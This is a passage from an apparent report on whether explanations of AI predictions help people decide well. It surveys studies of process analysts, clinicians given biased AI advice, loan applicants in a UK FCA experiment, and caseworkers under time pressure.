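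Some participants reached the expected answer for the wrong reason. In one task, they had to decide whether to recommend rehabilitation for a patient. The researchers expected them to say no, because the importance of rehabilitation kept changing as the case progressed. Four participants said no after looking only at the latest point on the chart. Counting only right answers would have overstated how many participants understood the chart.

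In an earlier task, one of these four participants had asked whether a value of −0.15 for no rehabilitation meant that prescribing rehabilitation would give +0.85. SHAP values don't work that way, as the share for time in the job in case 1 showed. If a process specialist has trouble working out the effect of a change from a share, a loan applicant is unlikely to manage it.

The participants who knew machine learning found the charts easier to read but were less willing to act on them. One refused to make some recommendations because the charts showed only correlations. The other four recommended actions more readily, often drawing on their general knowledge. The refusal seems justified. In one task, the researchers expected participants to recommend rehabilitation for all patients, because those who had it usually recovered quickly. But doctors may have prescribed it mainly to patients who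 were fit enough to benefit.

Seven of the eight participants wanted to know which actions were possible, and several wanted to change a fact and see what happened to the prediction. Counterfactual explanations offer something close to this. Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues warn, citing earlier research, that such tools can give people an illusion of control. Because the study had only eight participants and no comparison group, it is better evidence of how people misread charts than of how often they do. None of the tasks came from the participants' own work.

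*An Explainable Decision Support System for Predictive Process Analytics* (2022) describes a larger test, with 20 users, of a module built into IBM Process Mining, a commercial tool. The module uses Shapley values to explain forecasts, in this case of the cost of closing an account at an Italian bank. Thirteen of the users worked for an IT services company, five were students and two were both. All knew something about process mining, but none had used the module.

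After watching an eight-minute video, the users carried out 18 tasks and scored 86% on average. They rated the difficulty of the tasks at 2.39, where 2 is easy and 3 is neither easy nor difficult. Satisfaction was within the normal range for software, though the module scored slightly below average for how easy it was to get to know.

In most tasks, users had to find something on the screen, such as the predicted cost of a case or the factor that influenced it most. The score therefore shows that analysts can read the display. The developers concluded that the explanations were effective and efficient, but no task required a decision about a case. Everyone also used the same display, so the test can't show that the explanations improved anyone's work.

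The hardest task, with a score of 58%, was to explain a bar labelled "Current Cost > 18.82". This running cost wasn't in the original log. The developers had calculated it and added it to make the forecasts more accurate. Users who don't know what an input is can't judge whether it is a good reason. A clerk in case 1 would have the same problem with a bar labelled "4th event = Documents requested", which is how an index encoding would present the second request.

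### Clinicians and wrong advice

More is known about clinicians, and in some experiments researchers deliberately gave them bad advice. In the best-known of these, published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 American hospital clinicians short written cases about patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. In some cases they also saw an AI model's estimate, with or without a heat map showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced it.

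| Advice | Accuracy of diagnoses |
|---|---|
| None | 73.0% |
| Standard model | 75.9% |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% |

The biased models relied on irrelevant facts, such as treating old age as a sign of pneumonia. The heat maps gave clinicians a chance to notice this, but recovered only about 2 of the 11 points they had lost, a difference that was not statistically significant. Biased advice hurt these clinicians far more than good advice helped them, so the quality of the model mattered more for them than the explanation.

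That experiment used one kind of explanation, and later reviews cover many more. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* finds that explanations raised clinicians' trust or confidence in 24 of the 33 studies that assessed it. Of 34 studies that measured decisions, 23 reported better diagnoses and four found no significant change. Counting studies this way gives large and tiny effects equal weight. In one of the positive studies, explanations by example raised diagnostic accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%.

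Some of the gains also combine the effect of the explanation with the effect of the AI's advice. Neurosurgeons in one study improved from 82.5% to 88.5% when they had both the AI's diagnosis and an explanation of it. They did not do significantly better than with the diagnosis alone, so most of the improvement came from the AI's advice.

*Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of what affects clinicians' use of AI, found that wrong advice was still the biggest problem. Clinicians performed substantially worse when the AI was wrong, and they often could not tell right recommendations from wrong ones. Explanations often increased trust in very accurate systems and reduced it in error-prone ones, as they should, but occasionally they led clinicians to accept more wrong advice. More experienced clinicians tended to trust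 the AI less. This is sensible for the group as a whole, since they usually perform better without help, but it doesn't help them spot a particular mistake.

It is often hard to say why an explanation failed. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, which appears to be an earlier version of the review, found only five studies that measured clinicians' performance, decisions and attitudes together. If accuracy falls and researchers haven't recorded whether clinicians followed the advice, they can't tell whether the clinicians relied on it too much or were distracted.

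Some studies never give participants wrong advice. In *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, the software was right in every case. Anything that made participants agree with it more often would have improved their accuracy, including an empty explanation like the one in the numerical example. The researchers acknowledge this and recommend testing with software that makes errors.

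Another way to test whether explanations help is to make them wrong. For *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers shuffled the explanations for an AI's insulin doses so that facts about the patient appeared with the wrong contributions. Experts checked that none of the shuffled explanations happened to be plausible, and the researchers did not warn the doctors. If doctors follow the dose just as readily with shuffled explanations as with real ones, they aren't using the explanations to check it. The test covered only 10 cases, too few to measure a small difference.

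Language models raise the same problem because they can write a persuasive rationale for any diagnosis. According to *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, studies of physicians who use these models have mostly assessed whether the model's diagnosis was correct and neglected how its explanations influence the physician.

### People judging loan decisions

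The UK's FCA has published an experiment on explanations of credit decisions. Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025), in *Credit where credit is due*, recruited 8,860 UK adults online and asked each to imagine being the applicant in five cases. Participants saw the applicant's details, the decision and an explanation, then accepted or challenged the decision. They earned money for each correct answer.

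One case was a correct approval, one was a correct refusal, and three were wrong refusals. The researchers called a refusal wrong if their own model, based on real credit files, predicted that the person would keep up with payments. In one wrong refusal, the algorithm used a debt collection record that the applicant did not have. In another, it based the decision only on a past debt collection, although the applicant had an income of £180,000 and used just 11% of their available credit. In the third, it did not take into account an income of £280,000.

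Each participant received one of four explanations at random. One listed all the data available to the algorithm, including data it did not use, with the source of each item and the average for past applicants. Another listed only the inputs the algorithm considered, with their importance and direction. The other two combined these approaches, and one also gave the exact decision rule.

| Result | All available data | Inputs considered | Combination | Combination and rule |
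|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements, all five cases | 82% | 79% | 78% | 75% |
| Challenged the wrong debt record | 92% | 94% | 95% | 93% |
| Challenged the reliance on one input | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Challenged the ignored income | 51% | 40% | 36% | 31% |
| Confident that they could challenge a wrong decision | 72% | 78% | 76% | 76% |

People who learned more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident but made worse judgments. They were slightly better at spotting the wrong record, which they could check against the applicant's details, but much worse at questioning the algorithm's logic. Belton and colleagues hypothesize that seeing the logic led people to check whether the algorithm had followed it, when they should have asked whether it made sense, but the experiment was not designed to test the cause.

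The same thing could happen in case 1. Suppose the lender's letter lists the second request for documents among the facts that raised the risk. The applicant remembers sending the papers twice, sees that the letter is accurate, and accepts it. They may never ask why the lender's own request should count against them.

Teaching applicants which factor mattered most doesn't necessarily teach them how the lender decides. Only 67% of those who saw all the data could name the most important input, compared with 83% to 85% in the other groups. But 46% of those who saw all the data correctly described the algorithm's role, which was to compare the applicant with similar people and flag high risks for manual review. Among those who also saw the rule, only 34% did.

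The experiment had no group without an explanation, so it can compare explanations but can't show whether any of them is better than none. All the wrong decisions were refusals, so the experiment didn't test how well people spot loans they should not have received. A person who challenged every refusal would have scored 80%, but the participants did not do that, since about 94% accepted the correct refusal. The credit model was also simpler than a lender's would be.

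Belton and colleagues did not test counterfactuals, so their experiment can't show whether people who receive one change the right thing. For case 1, a researcher could show some people the SHAP shares and others the sentence about a debt ratio of 40% or a year in the job, then ask both groups which change would have got the loan. Only the sentence gives the answer. It would take longer to find out whether real applicants acted on it and whether the lender approved their next application.

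Challenging a decision was also easy for the participants. In practice, people have to write to a lender or a court. In Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal only about one in nine refusals. An explanation that helps people recognise a mistake may still not lead them to contest it.

Explanations can help people without specialist knowledge when the reason is something they can see. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, people without medical training annotated radiology reports, and explanations could improve their accuracy. The explanations identified the words that contributed most to the software's answer, so readers could look at those words in the report. The researchers made these explanations for the experiment from a simple model, and they caution that a chatbot's explanations may have a different effect.

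### From an experiment to a caseworker's day

Loan officers are in a position closer to that of clinicians than applicants, because they get advice on someone else's case and can override it. But most evidence on reliance comes from neither loan officers nor clinicians. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were members of the public or online workers, and many of the tasks did not match their expertise. Seven experiments used a simulated AI. The results describe how people in general respond to advice on an unfamiliar task, while a loan officer may have handled thousands of similar files.

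Experience could make explanations more useful. An officer may know, for example, that a certain employer pays staff through an agency, so a short time in the job means little. Familiarity with the explanations also helps. In interviews by Rizzi, Comuzzi and colleagues, participants with no background in machine learning worked much faster on their second scenario than on their first, whichever one they started with.

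But a caseworker has much less time for each case than a study volunteer. An officer who handles 60 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has seven and a half minutes for each, and explanations that take a minute to read would use up an hour of that day. Raees and Papangelis describe research in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. An officer whose manager counts closed files has less reason to check than a participant who earns money for each right answer.

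*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, another review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's ability in 11 of 57 studies. In three of those 11, clinicians still sometimes relied on the AI too much, particularly when its explanations seemed very reassuring or when the clinicians were short of time. Insurers' reviewers may face both conditions at once if software gives them a plausible reason for each denial and they have a long queue of files.

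Mistakes are also rarer at work than in experiments. In the British study, three of the five decisions were wrong, and the researchers had warned participants that the algorithm could make errors. If a lender's software is wrong on 2% of files, an officer who handles 60 files a day will get about one wrong recommendation. After a morning of correct recommendations, that officer will probably read the next explanation less carefully than a volunteer who expects errors. Explanations could therefore be less effective at work than in the laboratory.

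Trust also changes over weeks and months, and few experiments last long enough to capture this. *Optimal presentation of decision explanations* summarises earlier research in which trust in automated systems fell quickly after an error and was hard to restore. An officer who catches one bad recommendation might ignore good ones later. The opposite could happen in lending, because nobody finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Officers never see a refusal proved wrong, so they have little reason to stop trusting the software.

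Lenders and insurers could test explanations on their own staff, because their workflow software already records who decided each case and when. They could show explanations for a random half of the files, then compare the two halves on how long staff spent per file and how often they overrode the software. To measure appropriate reliance, they would also need cases whose right answer they know, such as insurance requests that an outside reviewer has decided. They could mix copies of these into the work list, some with wrong advice, and make sure no decision on a copy reached a patient.
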